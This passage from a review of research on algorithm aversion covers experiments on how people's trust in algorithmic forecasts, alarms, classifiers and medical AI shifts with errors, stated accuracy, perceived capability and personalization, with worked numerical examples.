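Prahl and Van Swol (2017) made a more even comparison by giving participants advice from either a computer or a person. Participants showed no general preference for human advice, but after bad advice, those advised by the computer reduced their reliance more than those advised by the person. Berger, Adam and colleagues (*Watch Me Improve*, 2020) found a similar pattern in a paid forecasting task with 452 people. Participants who had not seen an adviser's record relied about equally on the human and the algorithm. Those who had seen the adviser err relied less on the algorithm.

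These two experiments are better evidence that people forgive machines less than they forgive other people. Participants could fall back on their own judgment whether their adviser was a human or a computer, so leniency towards themselves cannot easily explain why the computer lost more trust.

### A better chance of being exactly right

In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) proposed an explanation for why people reject algorithms that does not assume prejudice against machines. In nine studies with 4,820 participants, they found that people have diminishing sensitivity to error. Going from a perfect forecast to a slightly wrong one bothers people more than going from a bad forecast to a slightly worse one. People with this preference will accept some large errors in exchange for more near-perfect forecasts.

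Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People’s Preferences for Predictions*, expresses the idea with a penalty for each forecast:

penalty = error^α

If α is 1, every extra unit of error counts the same. If α is 2, as in the squared errors that many statistical models minimize, large errors count disproportionately. If α is between 0 and 1, each extra unit counts less than the one before.

Suppose a bakery can use either an algorithm or an experienced baker to forecast how many loaves it will sell each day. These invented figures cover ten days:

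| | Algorithm | Baker |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the error, in loaves | 4 every day | 0 on four days, 1 on one day, 9 on five days |
| Average error (α = 1) | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Average squared error (α = 2) | 16.0 | 40.6 |
| Average square root of the error (α = 0.5) | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Days within one loaf of the truth | 0 | 5 |

The algorithm is more accurate on average, but it never comes within one loaf of the truth, while the baker does so on half the days. An owner with an α of 0.5 would therefore prefer the baker. That preference loses money if every unsold or missing loaf costs the same, but it is sensible in a competition that rewards only near-perfect guesses.

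The difference should matter most where outcomes are hard to predict. Even the best possible algorithm will rarely be nearly right there, so a more erratic human may seem to have a better chance. Dietvorst and Bharti found that people were less likely to use the best possible algorithm in more unpredictable domains, and that they preferred methods with more variable performance when everything else was equal.

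The 2015 experiments loosely fit this pattern. Seeing the model perform reduced people's willingness to use it most in the first laboratory experiment and least in the online ones. The model's forecasts correlated with actual outcomes at 0.53 for students and 0.92 for airline ranks, so the students were much harder to predict. But the tasks also differed in their participants, payment and how far the model outperformed people, any of which could explain the result.

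Dietvorst measured sensitivity to error more directly in 2025. Participants imagined predicting how many of a flower's five petals would have spots, then rated how happy they would be with errors of different sizes. Being wrong by one petal instead of exactly right lowered the average rating by 2.30 points on a nine-point scale, and no additional petal of error lowered it by more than 0.95. When another group rated how someone would feel about predicting a die roll, the first unit of error lowered the rating by 5.25 points, and no later unit lowered it by more than 0.20.

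In a related study, 250 people chose among three models for predicting a skewed set of outcomes. About 61% chose the model that predicted the most common outcome, which gives the best chance of being exactly right. Only 13% chose the one that predicted the mean, which minimizes the average squared error. Further studies found that such preferences influence choices even when bonuses are at stake.

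However, diminishing sensitivity cannot easily explain why participants rejected the model in the 2015 experiments. The model made smaller errors on average. It was also more often right or nearly right, and participants expected it to be. In the first laboratory experiment, participants earned a bonus only for forecasts within 5 percentiles of the correct answer, and they would have earned more by using the model, so even someone who cared only about near-perfect forecasts should have chosen it.

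### Attachment to one's own forecast

Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz (2025), in *Not So Averse After All*, argue that much of the aversion in earlier experiments is people's attachment to their own forecasts. People who have put effort into a forecast feel that it belongs to them. They also know the reasoning behind it, but are given none for the algorithm's forecast. They might resist another person's forecast for the same reasons, but many experiments don't include one for comparison.

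Kotzian and colleagues gave business practitioners two ready-made forecasts, one from a human and the other from either a second human or an algorithm. Participants used them to prepare a forecast for a superior, as managers often do in business planning. Across two experiments, they showed very little aversion to the algorithm. Their trust in a forecast did not affect how much they used it. Explanations slightly increased the use of forecasts, by similar amounts for those from humans and algorithms.

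The 2015 results support only part of this argument. Participants were more willing to choose the model over a stranger than over themselves, which could reflect attachment to their own judgment. But seeing the model perform lowered its use in both cases, and attachment to their own judgment does not explain the drop when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts.

Making forecasts does not seem to have made people much more attached to their own forecasts either. In the larger online experiment, people who had made practice forecasts without seeing the model chose it more often than any other group, at 60%. Participants also chose before making the forecasts that counted, so they had no finished forecast to give up. The attachment argument applies better to studies that measure weight of advice, because participants in those studies have already made a forecast when they receive the advice.

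Kotzian and colleagues did find one difference in how participants treated algorithms and humans. Participants were more likely to notice that a source had the better record when it was human, and an algorithm had to be much further ahead before they saw it as superior. This could help explain why seeing the model outperform the human swayed participants so little in 2015. They may not have given the model full credit for its better record.

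### Replications and longer experience

*Replication report resources*, another chapter of the online guide, identifies only one published replication of the larger online experiment, a close replication by Jung and Seiter in 2021 that found an effect of similar size. In the replication, 67% of people who had seen no forecasts chose the algorithm, compared with 47% of those who had seen both forecasters. In the original, the shares were 54% and 42%. Participants in the replication were more willing to use an algorithm at the start, but seeing its errors still put many of them off.

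*Blame the machine?* describes a looser replication with 288 graduate students and young professionals in Germany, who could let an algorithm decide which employees to promote or dismiss. They tended to delegate dismissals more readily than promotions, but this depended heavily on whether they could test the algorithm first and on how much they trusted its forecasts and those of humans. How people react to an algorithm's record may therefore depend on whether they want to make the decision themselves.

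All these experiments measured a choice after a short trial, but Freisinger, Unfried and Schneider (2022), in *The adoption of algorithmic decision-making agents over time*, followed 474 people through seven paid rounds. In each round, participants saw three crowdfunding projects, either predicted which would succeed or let an AI system do it, and then received feedback. At first, people used the system more if they had learned that others had succeeded with it, and less if it was costly to use. These differences shrank over time, and use of the system rose in every version of the experiment.

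*Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience* tested the same idea over 40 rounds in which participants predicted whether a share price would rise or fall. According to Freisinger and colleagues, aversion declined as people compared their own results with those of an algorithm that made mistakes but outperformed them.

These studies suggest that early errors can put people off an algorithm only temporarily. People in the crowdfunding experiment could try the system for one round and change their minds in the next, while the 2015 participants had to commit to their choice. People may be more willing to try a system when they risk so little, and trying it gives them more chances to learn which source is better.

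People may use the system more without becoming more confident in it, because leaving the prediction to the system also saves effort, which may become more attractive by the seventh round. Because Freisinger and colleagues gave everyone feedback, their experiment cannot show how much more people would have used the system if they had never seen it fail.

### Showing that the algorithm can learn

Letting people adjust forecasts can make them more willing to use an imperfect algorithm. Another approach is to show them that the algorithm improves. In the four 2015 experiments that included these questions, participants rated the human as better than the model at learning from mistakes, with average ratings from 3.67 to 3.91 on a scale from 1 (model much better) to 5 (human much better). They rated the model as better at weighing information consistently, with averages from 2.05 to 2.49.

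People have a reason to treat the same error differently if they think a human will correct it and an algorithm will repeat it. Berger and colleagues tested this by showing some participants an adviser whose forecasts improved over time. People relied less on an algorithm that did not learn after seeing its record, but this reduction disappeared when the algorithm showed that it could learn.

Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that consumers avoid algorithms partly because they assume that algorithms, unlike people, cannot learn from mistakes. Highlighting an algorithm's ability to learn made consumers more willing to trust and choose it.

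It is less clear whether people value learning itself or only the better forecasts that come with it. An algorithm that improves is most accurate at the end, so people may rely on it because they expect its recent accuracy to continue. An experiment could compare it with an algorithm that had the same final accuracy from the start. If people relied more on the one that had improved, they would be responding to its ability to learn and not only to its latest results.

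The models in the 2015 experiments were fixed formulas, so participants were right that the models would not learn. They were less realistic about their own learning. The 206 people who saw both forecasters under different payment rules rated themselves better than the model at improving with practice (3.85 on average), but their forecasts missed by an average of 29.1 percentiles during practice and 28.6 when money was at stake.

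## Stated and experienced failure rates: alarms and classifiers

Dietvorst and colleagues built one model for each task, so everyone who watched it saw much the same level of accuracy. Their experiments show what happens when people see errors, but not how much it matters whether an algorithm fails in 5% of cases or 40%. To study that, researchers have to vary the failure rate by stating an accuracy figure, letting people experience errors at a set rate, or both.

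People may doubt a stated failure rate or not know how to interpret it. Experience is more convincing, but most people see too few cases to judge an algorithm well. If a model is right 80% of the time, about one user in five will see it get 14 or fewer of the first 20 cases right, which would suggest an accuracy of 70% or less.

### Predicting second dates

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) combined the two methods. In the study, 1,994 US online workers saw information about 40 real speed dates, including how one person had rated the other's looks, sincerity and intelligence. The workers predicted whether the rater would want a second date, saw a machine learning model's prediction, and could then change their answer.

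Some workers read nothing about the model's accuracy, while others read that it had been right in 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of cases in an earlier test. These figures were true, because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies. All four made the same predictions on the 40 dates used in the experiment, so any difference in behavior came from the stated figure alone. After 20 dates, a feedback screen showed workers their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%.

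Yin and colleagues measured acceptance in two ways:

agreement fraction = final answers that match the model / all answers

switch fraction = answers changed to match the model / first answers that differed from it

Someone who initially disagrees with the model on 8 of 20 dates and switches to its prediction on 4 of them has an agreement fraction of 16/20 = 0.8 and a switch fraction of 4/8 = 0.5. The switch fraction is the better measure of the model's influence because the agreement fraction includes 12 answers that the person would have given anyway. At the end, workers also rated their trust in the model from 1 to 10.

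Before the feedback, workers who had read a figure of 90% or 95% followed the model more often than those who had read 60%, 70% or no figure. There were few clear differences within either group, so a figure of 60% or 70% had roughly the same effect as no figure. After the feedback, the share of variation explained by the stated figure fell from 3.6% to 0.7% for agreement, from 6.1% to 1.4% for switching and from 4.9% to 0.8% for reported trust.

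Two further experiments varied the accuracy shown on the feedback screen. In one, 757 workers read that the model was 60% or 90% accurate, and later learned that it had been right on 55% or 100% of the first 20 dates. Those who saw 100% still followed the model more if they had first read 90% rather than 60%. Among those who saw 55%, the earlier figure no longer made a detectable difference. In the other experiment, 1,042 workers read 50% or 90% and then saw 55%, 80% or 100%. The feedback affected how often they followed the model and how much they said they trusted it, whichever figure they had read first. The stated figure still made a difference, even after feedback of 55%, probably because 50% and 90% are further apart than 60% and 90%.

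Yin and colleagues call the figure on the feedback screen "observed accuracy", but workers never learned whether any single prediction was right. They were given a second stated accuracy figure, which was more recent and described the cases they had worked on. The experiments are therefore good evidence of how people combine two stated figures, but weaker evidence of how they respond to seeing an algorithm make errors.

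This may explain a contrast with the 2015 forecasting experiments, where people who saw both records became less willing to use the model. In the first speed-dating experiment, workers followed the model more after the feedback, even if they had read that it was 95% accurate and then saw it score 80%. They had seen a summary instead of a series of mistakes, and could accept or reject each prediction separately.

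If workers had compared the model only with its stated accuracy, they should have lost trust when it scored 80% instead of 95%. Yin and colleagues suggest that workers compared it with themselves, since only 68 of the 1,994 had been at least as accurate as the model. The one exception was when the model had a stated accuracy of 90% and scored 55%, where even workers who had scored below 55% did not clearly follow it more.

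People who judge a model against themselves need to know how good they are. In *Knowing About Knowing*, 249 people solved logic problems with an AI's advice, and those who overestimated their own performance relied on the AI too little. A tutorial that showed people their mistakes made their self-assessments more accurate. But it only slightly helped those who had overrated themselves, and those who had underrated themselves relied on the AI less appropriately afterwards.

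### How reliable an aid has to be

Research on automated aids, such as warning systems for pilots and drivers, began long before these experiments. Much of it was about how reliable an aid must be to improve people's work. In 2007, Wickens and Dixon drew on 16 studies for 35 comparisons between people with an imperfect aid and people without one. According to *Separation Management*, a report for the US aviation regulator by Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), Wickens and Dixon scored each comparison as positive if the aid significantly improved performance, negative if it significantly worsened it, and zero otherwise. They then fitted a line relating the scores to reliability, the share of cases the aid got right. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability (95% confidence interval 63% to 77%), and below that point an aid was more likely to harm performance than to help it.

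Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with 34 comparisons from 12 studies, using the size of each difference instead of its statistical significance. Their line was

d = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

which crosses zero at 4.64/7.11, or about 65%. The confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%, so the data hardly pin the threshold down. Only two of the 12 studies found any harm from an aid, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks.

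The 70% figure also describes performance rather than acceptance. In some experiments, poor aids made people perform worse. This suggests that people keep using or attending to poor aids, because an aid they ignored could not harm their performance unless it distracted them.

Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) had students search pictures of terrain for a camouflaged soldier with the help of an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable aid unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation increased both trust and use, even when neither was warranted. A failure rate alone therefore cannot predict acceptance, because people also respond to explanations of the failures.

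### Language models that fail at a set rate

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested whether failure rates affect people's reliance on generative AI. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from written instructions. One, three or five of the attempts failed. Participants guessed each result in advance, earning $0.10 for each correct guess, and then saw a summary of the tool's record.

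Next, participants bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, this time with instructions they would write themselves. A successful diagram earned $0.50. The researchers drew a random price for each task, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool. Bids did not affect the price, so participants did best by bidding what they thought the tool was worth.

The last column of the table shows what each use would earn on average, before subtracting the price, if the tool kept failing at the same rate.

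| Failures seen | Average bid | Average earnings per use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 in 10 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 in 10 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

Bids fell by about the same amount at each step, with no sign of a threshold near 70%. They also fell much less than the tool's value. Between the best and the worst record, average earnings dropped by 20 cents and bids by only 6. People who saw the best record bid furthest below what the tool could earn. Some may have disliked the risk of paying for nothing, and others may have doubted that they could describe the diagram well enough for even a good tool to draw it correctly.

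Anthis and colleagues also varied which diagrams the tool got wrong. They expected failures on simple diagrams to discourage people more than failures on complex ones, because people find simple diagrams easy. Average bids were $0.23 when the tool failed on simple diagrams and $0.25 when it failed on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Both patterns were fairly easy to notice, and users who know where a tool fails can avoid using it there. A tool with the same failure rate but no visible pattern might lose more users, which Anthis and colleagues propose to test.

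*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) argues that whether an AI system helps also depends on what it adds to the user's own knowledge. Suppose a person and an AI are each right in 80% of yes-or-no cases. If their errors are independent, both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%, so when they agree, they are right 94% of the time (64/68). If the AI uses the same evidence as the person and makes the same mistakes, they always agree and are right only 80% of the time. The second AI is as accurate as the first but adds nothing, so no single accuracy threshold can separate useful systems from useless ones.

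### False alarms and misses

A detector can fail by sounding when nothing is wrong, which is a false alarm, or by staying silent when something is, which is a miss. Suppose a factory tests 1,000 parts, of which 20 are faulty, and can choose between two detectors:

| | Sensitive detector | Cautious detector |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 20 | 2 |
| Misses | 0 | 18 |
| False alarms | 18 | 0 |
| Overall failure rate | 1.8% | 1.8% |
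| Alarms that are true | 20 of 38 (53%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |
| Silences that are right | 962 of 962 (100%) | 980 of 998 (98.2%) |

Both detectors are right 98.2% of the time, although one finds every fault and the other finds a tenth of them. A detector that never sounded an alarm would still be right 98% of the time.

Workers should also respond differently to the two detectors. They should check each alarm from the sensitive one, but can relax when it is silent. They can act immediately on every alarm from the cautious one, but have to keep inspecting the parts it passes.

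People respond to these differences. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) combined results from 22 studies in which people used a detector while doing another task. For each extra percentage point in the share of alarms that were true, people acted on alarms without checking them about 0.74 points more often. For each extra point in the share of silences that were correct, they trusted silence without checking about 0.89 points more often. At the first rate, the factory's workers would act on the cautious detector's alarms without checking them about 35 points more often (0.74 × 47), despite the identical overall failure rates.

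The share of true alarms also depends on how common faults are. If 200 of the 1,000 parts were faulty, the sensitive detector would find all 200 and raise about 15 false alarms, assuming it flagged the same share of good parts as before. Its overall failure rate would fall only from 1.8% to 1.5%, but the share of its alarms that were true would rise from 53% to 93%. Workers could therefore come to trust the detector in a factory where faults are common but ignore it where they are rare.

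Sometimes the overall failure rate is unclear because it depends on which cases are counted. Rein and colleagues evaluated software that warns air traffic controllers when aircraft may come too close to each other. The software's reliability was above the confidence interval for the threshold when they counted a large set of aircraft pairs that were never in danger as correct silences, but below it when they left out all correct silences. Controllers generally believed that the software gave too many false or unnecessary warnings.

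*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) compared false alarms with misses at the same overall failure rate. In the experiment, 32 students used a joystick to keep a moving target in place while watching a gauge for faults. Some had no aid, some had a perfect one, and the rest had one that was wrong in 40% of trials. Its errors were either all false alarms or all misses, and the students using it knew which to expect.

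Students whose aid gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.37 seconds for students whose aid missed faults. The slower group appear to have checked the gauge before responding, but they still reported a fault after 35% of the false alarms. The other students overlooked only 5% of the faults their aid missed, because they watched the gauge closely themselves.

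False alarms also made students trust the aid less when it was silent. If an aid never misses a fault, its user doesn't need to watch the gauge until the alarm sounds. Yet students whose aid gave false alarms but never missed a fault did worse at the joystick task than students with a perfect aid, even while both aids were silent. Overall, they also detected faults less well than students with no aid, whereas students whose aid missed faults did about as well as those with no aid. Each group had only about eight students, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

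People who judge a system from a description may worry more about missed cases than about false alarms. Yin and colleagues cite a survey by Kay and colleagues about four imagined applications, including electricity monitoring. Respondents tended to care more about how many real cases a system would catch than about how many of its alarms would be true, though this varied between applications. Daily users may be more bothered by false alarms, because they notice every one and may never learn of a miss.

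Studies that record only whether an algorithm is reliable mix these cases together. This may be one reason Li and colleagues found no clear effect of reliability on acceptance in their meta-analysis.

### Grave consequences

People may accept a failure rate for one decision but not for another. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) found in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* that people rejected a superior algorithm more often when a mistake would have more serious consequences.

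According to an earlier version of the paper, *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion* (2021), participants imagined running a business and chose whether an algorithm or human experts should provide its service. In three scenarios, an error could do great harm: driving passengers, reading medical scans and assessing criminal cases. The other three involved matching people for dates, choosing recipes and forecasting the weather. Each participant saw one scenario and read that the algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the experts 60%.

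In every version, participants received €2 plus another €4 if the service succeeded, so they could expect €4.80 with the algorithm and €4.40 with the experts. Choosing the experts cost them 40 cents on average and would also have led to more failures. Filiz and colleagues call the result a tragedy because people were most likely to reject the better option where failure would do the most damage.

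The result fits Dietvorst's suggestion that people ask whether an algorithm is good enough. People may tolerate a 30% failure rate for recipes but not for medical scans, even if the experts fail more often. But the tasks differ in more than their consequences. Many people already rely on computers for weather forecasts but may want an accountable human to assess criminal cases.

Yin and colleagues raised the stakes by paying workers $0.10 for each correct answer and found no effect. Filiz and colleagues kept the payment the same and varied the imagined harm to other people, so the two results are compatible.

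### Knowing an algorithm's record

An accuracy figure may also mean more to people who already know something about algorithms. Mahmud, Islam and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding algorithm appreciation*, asked 327 people to forecast the S&P 500, an index of US share prices, one month ahead. Participants then saw a forecast attributed to an algorithm and could revise their own. One group also read that the algorithm was more accurate than professional investment advisers about 80% of the time.

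People who read this trusted algorithms more, and those who trusted them more gave the forecast more weight. People familiar with algorithms also trusted them more, and this link was stronger in the group that knew the algorithm's record. Familiarity with the stock market made no detectable difference to trust.

The evidence that the record matters more to people who know algorithms is weak, because the estimated effect (0.235) is less than twice its standard error (0.127). The questions also measured trust in algorithms in general, not in the one that made the forecast, and participants answered them after revising their estimates.

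Some participants misread the figure as a measure of how often the algorithm was right or wrong. Explaining why they had changed their forecasts, one mentioned its "80% accuracy rate" and another wrote that it was correct 80% of the time. But they had read that it beat professional advisers 80% of the time, which does not show how large its errors were or how often its forecasts were close to the truth.

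## Perceived capability: dating, stock analysis and medical diagnosis

The forecasters in the last experiment received a figure that compared the algorithm with professionals, though some of them misread it. People choosing between a matchmaker and a dating program, or between a doctor and a diagnostic system, usually have no such figure and must rely on what they already believe machines can do. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, describe a "softer" form of aversion, in which people prefer a human in the abstract without clear evidence about which performs better. This preference is a guess, and it leaves them worse off only if the algorithm is in fact better.

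### Objective and subjective tasks

In *Let the Machine Decide*, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) summarize six experiments, with more than 56,000 participants, on when people rely on algorithms. They start from the idea that people think machines are capable of logic but not of emotion or intuition. People should therefore expect an algorithm to do well at objective tasks, which involve measurable facts, and badly at subjective ones, which depend on opinion or intuition.

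One of the experiments covered 26 tasks. Some participants rated how far they would trust a well-qualified human with each task, and others rated an algorithm. Bo, Mok and colleagues (2024), in *Does GPT Distrust Algorithms?*, list how objective people considered the tasks, from 78 for piloting a plane down to 22 for recommending music. Predicting stocks scored 58, hiring and firing employees 49, and recommending a romantic partner 26. The measure of aversion was

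trust gap = average trust in the human expert − average trust in the algorithm

People trusted the human significantly more in 20 of the 26 tasks (77%). The largest gap was for writing a news article, at 42 points on a 100-point scale.

The more objective a task seemed, the more people trusted an algorithm with it (a correlation of 0.47). The link with the trust gap was weaker (−0.27). Objectivity accounts for about 22% of the variation in how much people trusted the algorithm, but only 7% of the variation in the gap (the squares of the correlations). One likely reason is that people also trust human experts more at objective tasks, such as flying a plane, where skill is easier to check than in music criticism.

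Castelo and colleagues then tested the idea outside a questionnaire, using four Facebook advertisements that offered dating or financial advice from either a human or an algorithm. For dating advice, 2.1% of people clicked on the advertisement for the human and 0.5% on the one for the algorithm. For financial advice, the figures were 1.8% and 1.6%, which Castelo and colleagues treat as equal.

Clicks are behavior, so they avoid the doubt about whether people act as they say they would. But a click shows only that someone was interested, not that they would follow the advice. Facebook also decides who sees which advertisement, so the four audiences may not have been alike. And dating differs from finance in ways other than objectivity, such as being more intimate, and people's preferences in partners vary more than their preference for profit.

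### Changing what people believe

A better test keeps the task the same and changes how people see it. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020) describes a second pair of advertisements, both for dating advice from an algorithm. One only mentioned the algorithm, while the other added that, according to studies, objective and quantifiable data are the best guide to choosing whom to date. More people clicked on the advertisement that cited studies.

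In another experiment, participants forecast a stock index after reading that share prices depend either on numerical indicators or on feelings and intuition. Some people given each description also read that algorithms can create art and music and understand emotions. Average reliance on the algorithm was 0.22 among those who read that prices depend on intuition but did not read about these abilities, and between 0.36 and 0.41 in the other three groups. When people believed that the algorithm could handle intuition, it did not matter whether the task seemed to need intuition.

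This is fairly direct evidence that beliefs about capability affect acceptance, because the task and the algorithm stayed the same. It does not show that the extra acceptance was deserved, since the ability to write music does not make a program better at forecasting an index.

Castelo and colleagues recommend telling people that an algorithm outperforms humans to improve their opinion of it, but warn that this may not be enough for subjective tasks, because people are less likely to believe the evidence there. That doubt is somewhat reasonable. "More accurate than a human" has a clear meaning for a weather forecast, but for joke recommendations it depends on how someone has defined a good joke, and people may reject that definition along with the claim.

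Later work complicates the division into objective and subjective tasks. Antoniou found no aversion to algorithms even though some of the economic questions were subjective, and Logg and colleagues found algorithm appreciation in their dating experiment. The answers did not affect participants' own lives in either case, so a task's subjectivity may put people off algorithms mostly when the decision is about them.

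Human-like abilities are also different from a human-like manner. *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (2026) describes an AI that interviewed people about their taste in images. Participants could feel it understood their preferences without feeling they were with another person. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026), an experiment with 270 people on an AI assistant built into an online platform, also found that perceived intelligence, ability and human-likeness were distinct in people's answers. Giving a program a name and a face may therefore do little to reassure a user who doubts it can do the job.

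### The unique patient

People are not comfortable leaving diagnosis to a machine, even though diagnosing a disease scored 77 for objectivity, one point below piloting a plane. Their comfort therefore depends on more than how objective the task is.

In ten experiments published in 2019, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge found that people preferred a human to an equally accurate AI for diagnosis, screening and treatment. The preference appeared in both real and imagined choices, whether people saw one provider or compared two. People were less likely to use the automated service and would pay less for it. They also responded less to differences in performance when the provider was an AI.

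Longoni and colleagues attribute this to what they call uniqueness neglect, the worry that an AI is less able than a human to take account of a patient's particular characteristics and circumstances. A patient can have this worry without doubting the AI's average accuracy. If a system diagnoses 90% of patients correctly, a patient can accept that figure and still think, "I am not a typical patient, so I will be among the other 10%." Some patients who think so will be right, but only 10% of all patients are misdiagnosed, so if the belief is common, most of those who hold it are mistaken.

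Three of the experiments created situations in which the worry should not arise. Resistance disappeared when the AI's care was described as personalized, when the patient was someone else, and when the AI supported a doctor's decision instead of replacing it. People apparently consider standard treatment good enough for the average patient but not for themselves.

NYU Stern, the business school where Bonezzi works, concludes that physicians should verify and endorse an AI's recommendations. But the experiment with a doctor is harder to interpret than the other two, because any one of three changes could have removed the resistance. When a doctor makes the decision, the AI becomes an adviser, somebody can notice what is unusual about the patient, and the expected quality of the diagnosis probably rises.

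*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports an experiment that tailored an AI's advice to the context of the decision, rather than just describing care as personalized. The tailoring changed participants' decisions, and their average rating of how much the AI had affected them rose from 4.46 to 5.20. None of the other seven measures of how they saw the AI changed significantly, and most of the effects were probably smaller than 0.4 standard deviations. Personalization can apparently change what people do with advice without much changing their opinion of the adviser.

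Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, found another explanation for resistance to medical AI, which may compete with uniqueness neglect or complement it. People resist medical AI partly because they find algorithms hard to understand and partly because they wrongly think they understand how doctors decide. A patient who could not explain how a dermatologist recognizes a melanoma may still feel that the dermatologist's judgment is easier to understand than the program's. This comparison is unfair to the AI for reasons unrelated to accuracy or personal attention.

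### What a more accurate AI is worth

In an exchange with Longoni and colleagues, Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) considered whether patients would accept an AI if it performed well enough. They praised Longoni's experiments and the idea of uniqueness neglect, but pointed out that people had preferred the human only when the two providers had performed equally well in the past. When people knew that the AI had outperformed the human, they clearly preferred the AI. Pezzo and Beckstead worried that other researchers would cite the work as proof that greater accuracy cannot overcome resistance to AI, when the data had shown that it can.

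Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute* (2020) that they had never claimed otherwise. Their finding was about what happens when all else is equal. Resistance is one consideration that people weigh against others, such as cost and performance. In the language of decision research this is a compensatory process, in which a strength in one respect can make up for a weakness in another. A simple version is

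value of a provider = (a × accuracy) − price − c

where a is what one percentage point of accuracy is worth to the patient in money, and c is the patient's dislike of automated care, which is zero for a human provider.

Suppose a patient values each percentage point of accuracy at $10 (a) and having a human doctor at $50 (c), both invented figures. At equal accuracy and price, this patient always chooses the doctor, so an experiment that offered only equal providers would make the resistance look absolute. But the patient would choose an AI that was more than 5 percentage points more accurate at the same price, or more than $50 cheaper at the same accuracy. In some of the 2019 experiments, people gave an AI less credit for better results. If this patient did the same and valued the AI's extra accuracy at only $5 a point, they would still choose it at the same price, but only if its lead were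 more than 10 points.

The two sides agree on the facts but differ on what to emphasize. I side with Pezzo and Beckstead, because patients will rarely encounter an AI that is exactly as good as a doctor, even though that case is useful in experiments.

### Moral decisions

Accuracy may matter less when a decision is a moral one. Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, reported nine studies on driving, law, medicine and the military. People objected to machines making morally important decisions in all four fields, even when the decisions turned out well. This objection was associated with a belief that machines cannot fully think or feel. That belief concerns a different kind of capability, having a mind rather than being accurate.

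Bigman and Gray then tried three ways to make such decisions more acceptable. They limited the machine to advising a human, presented it as more able to feel, and presented it as more expert. Some of these showed promise, but the aversion was hard to eliminate. Stated expertise therefore seems to increase acceptance of moral decisions less than a better record increases acceptance of diagnoses, although the two sets of experiments used different questions, so their results are not directly comparable.

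*How Humans Judge Machines*, a book that compares Americans' reactions to the same actions by humans and machines, offers a possible reason. Across dozens of experiments, it found that people judge a machine mainly by the harm it does, but judge a human by both harm and intention. A surgeon who loses a patient can point to good intentions, but a machine gets little credit for them, so people have one less reason to forgive a machine when its decision hurts someone.

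### Capability and personalization together

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and six others, combines Castelo and colleagues' emphasis on perceived capability with Longoni and colleagues' emphasis on what people think machines overlook. Its Capability–Personalization Framework predicts that people will prefer AI if they think it is more capable than humans at the task and that the task needs no personalization, and will otherwise prefer a human.

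This gives four combinations. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives examples of three:

- People think AI is more capable, and personalization is unnecessary: forecasting a product's sales, or estimating the period of a painting.
- AI is as good as people or better, but personalization is necessary: diagnosing skin cancer, or recommending films.
- AI has not proved itself, and personalization is hardly needed: running an experiment with human participants.

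In the fourth combination, people think that AI is less capable and that the task needs a personal approach, so they have two reasons to choose a human.

To test the framework, Qin and colleagues collected 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. The studies covered 93 decision contexts, according to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025). Coders rated how capable AI seemed in each context and how much personalization the context called for, and the researchers sorted the studies by these ratings.

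When both conditions held, people preferred AI, with a Cohen's d of 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). Otherwise they preferred humans, with a d of −0.50 (−0.63 to −0.37). If individual answers follow a bell curve, the average response to AI was more favorable than about 61% of responses to humans in the first case, and less favorable than about 69% of them in the second.

The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* reports the result for each of the four combinations in three analyses. The first splits the contexts at the median rating, the second leaves out eight extreme results, and the third leaves out studies of below-median quality.

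| Rated capability of AI | Rated need for personalization | Split at the median | Without outliers | Better studies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| High | High | −0.36 | −0.43 | −0.39 |
| Low | High | −0.40 | −0.36 | −0.44 |
| Low | Low | −0.70 | −0.47 | −0.67 |

Only the top row is positive in every column, as the framework predicts. Where coders rated AI as capable, a need for personalization lowered acceptance by 0.56 to 0.70. In the bottom rows, where they rated it as less capable, acceptance was surprisingly a little higher in contexts that needed personalization, though the confidence intervals overlap. Once people think a human would do the job better, they may not care that it is also personal.

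These averages combine very different results. In the median split, the effects in the top row have a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.35. If they follow a bell curve, about 28% of similar studies would find aversion even when both conditions for appreciation hold. "Only if" fairly describes the averages, but it would not reliably predict how people respond to any single product.

Qin and colleagues also tested whether other features of a task predicted appreciation. Thirteen coders rated how much logical reasoning and emotion each context involved. Logical reasoning did not predict appreciation. People still slightly preferred humans in highly analytical contexts that needed little personalization (−0.20). Emotion made little difference once capability was taken into account. Where AI was rated as capable, d was 0.18 in emotional contexts and 0.07 in unemotional ones, and neither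 figure is reliably different from zero. Where AI was rated as less capable, the figures were −0.50 and −0.53.

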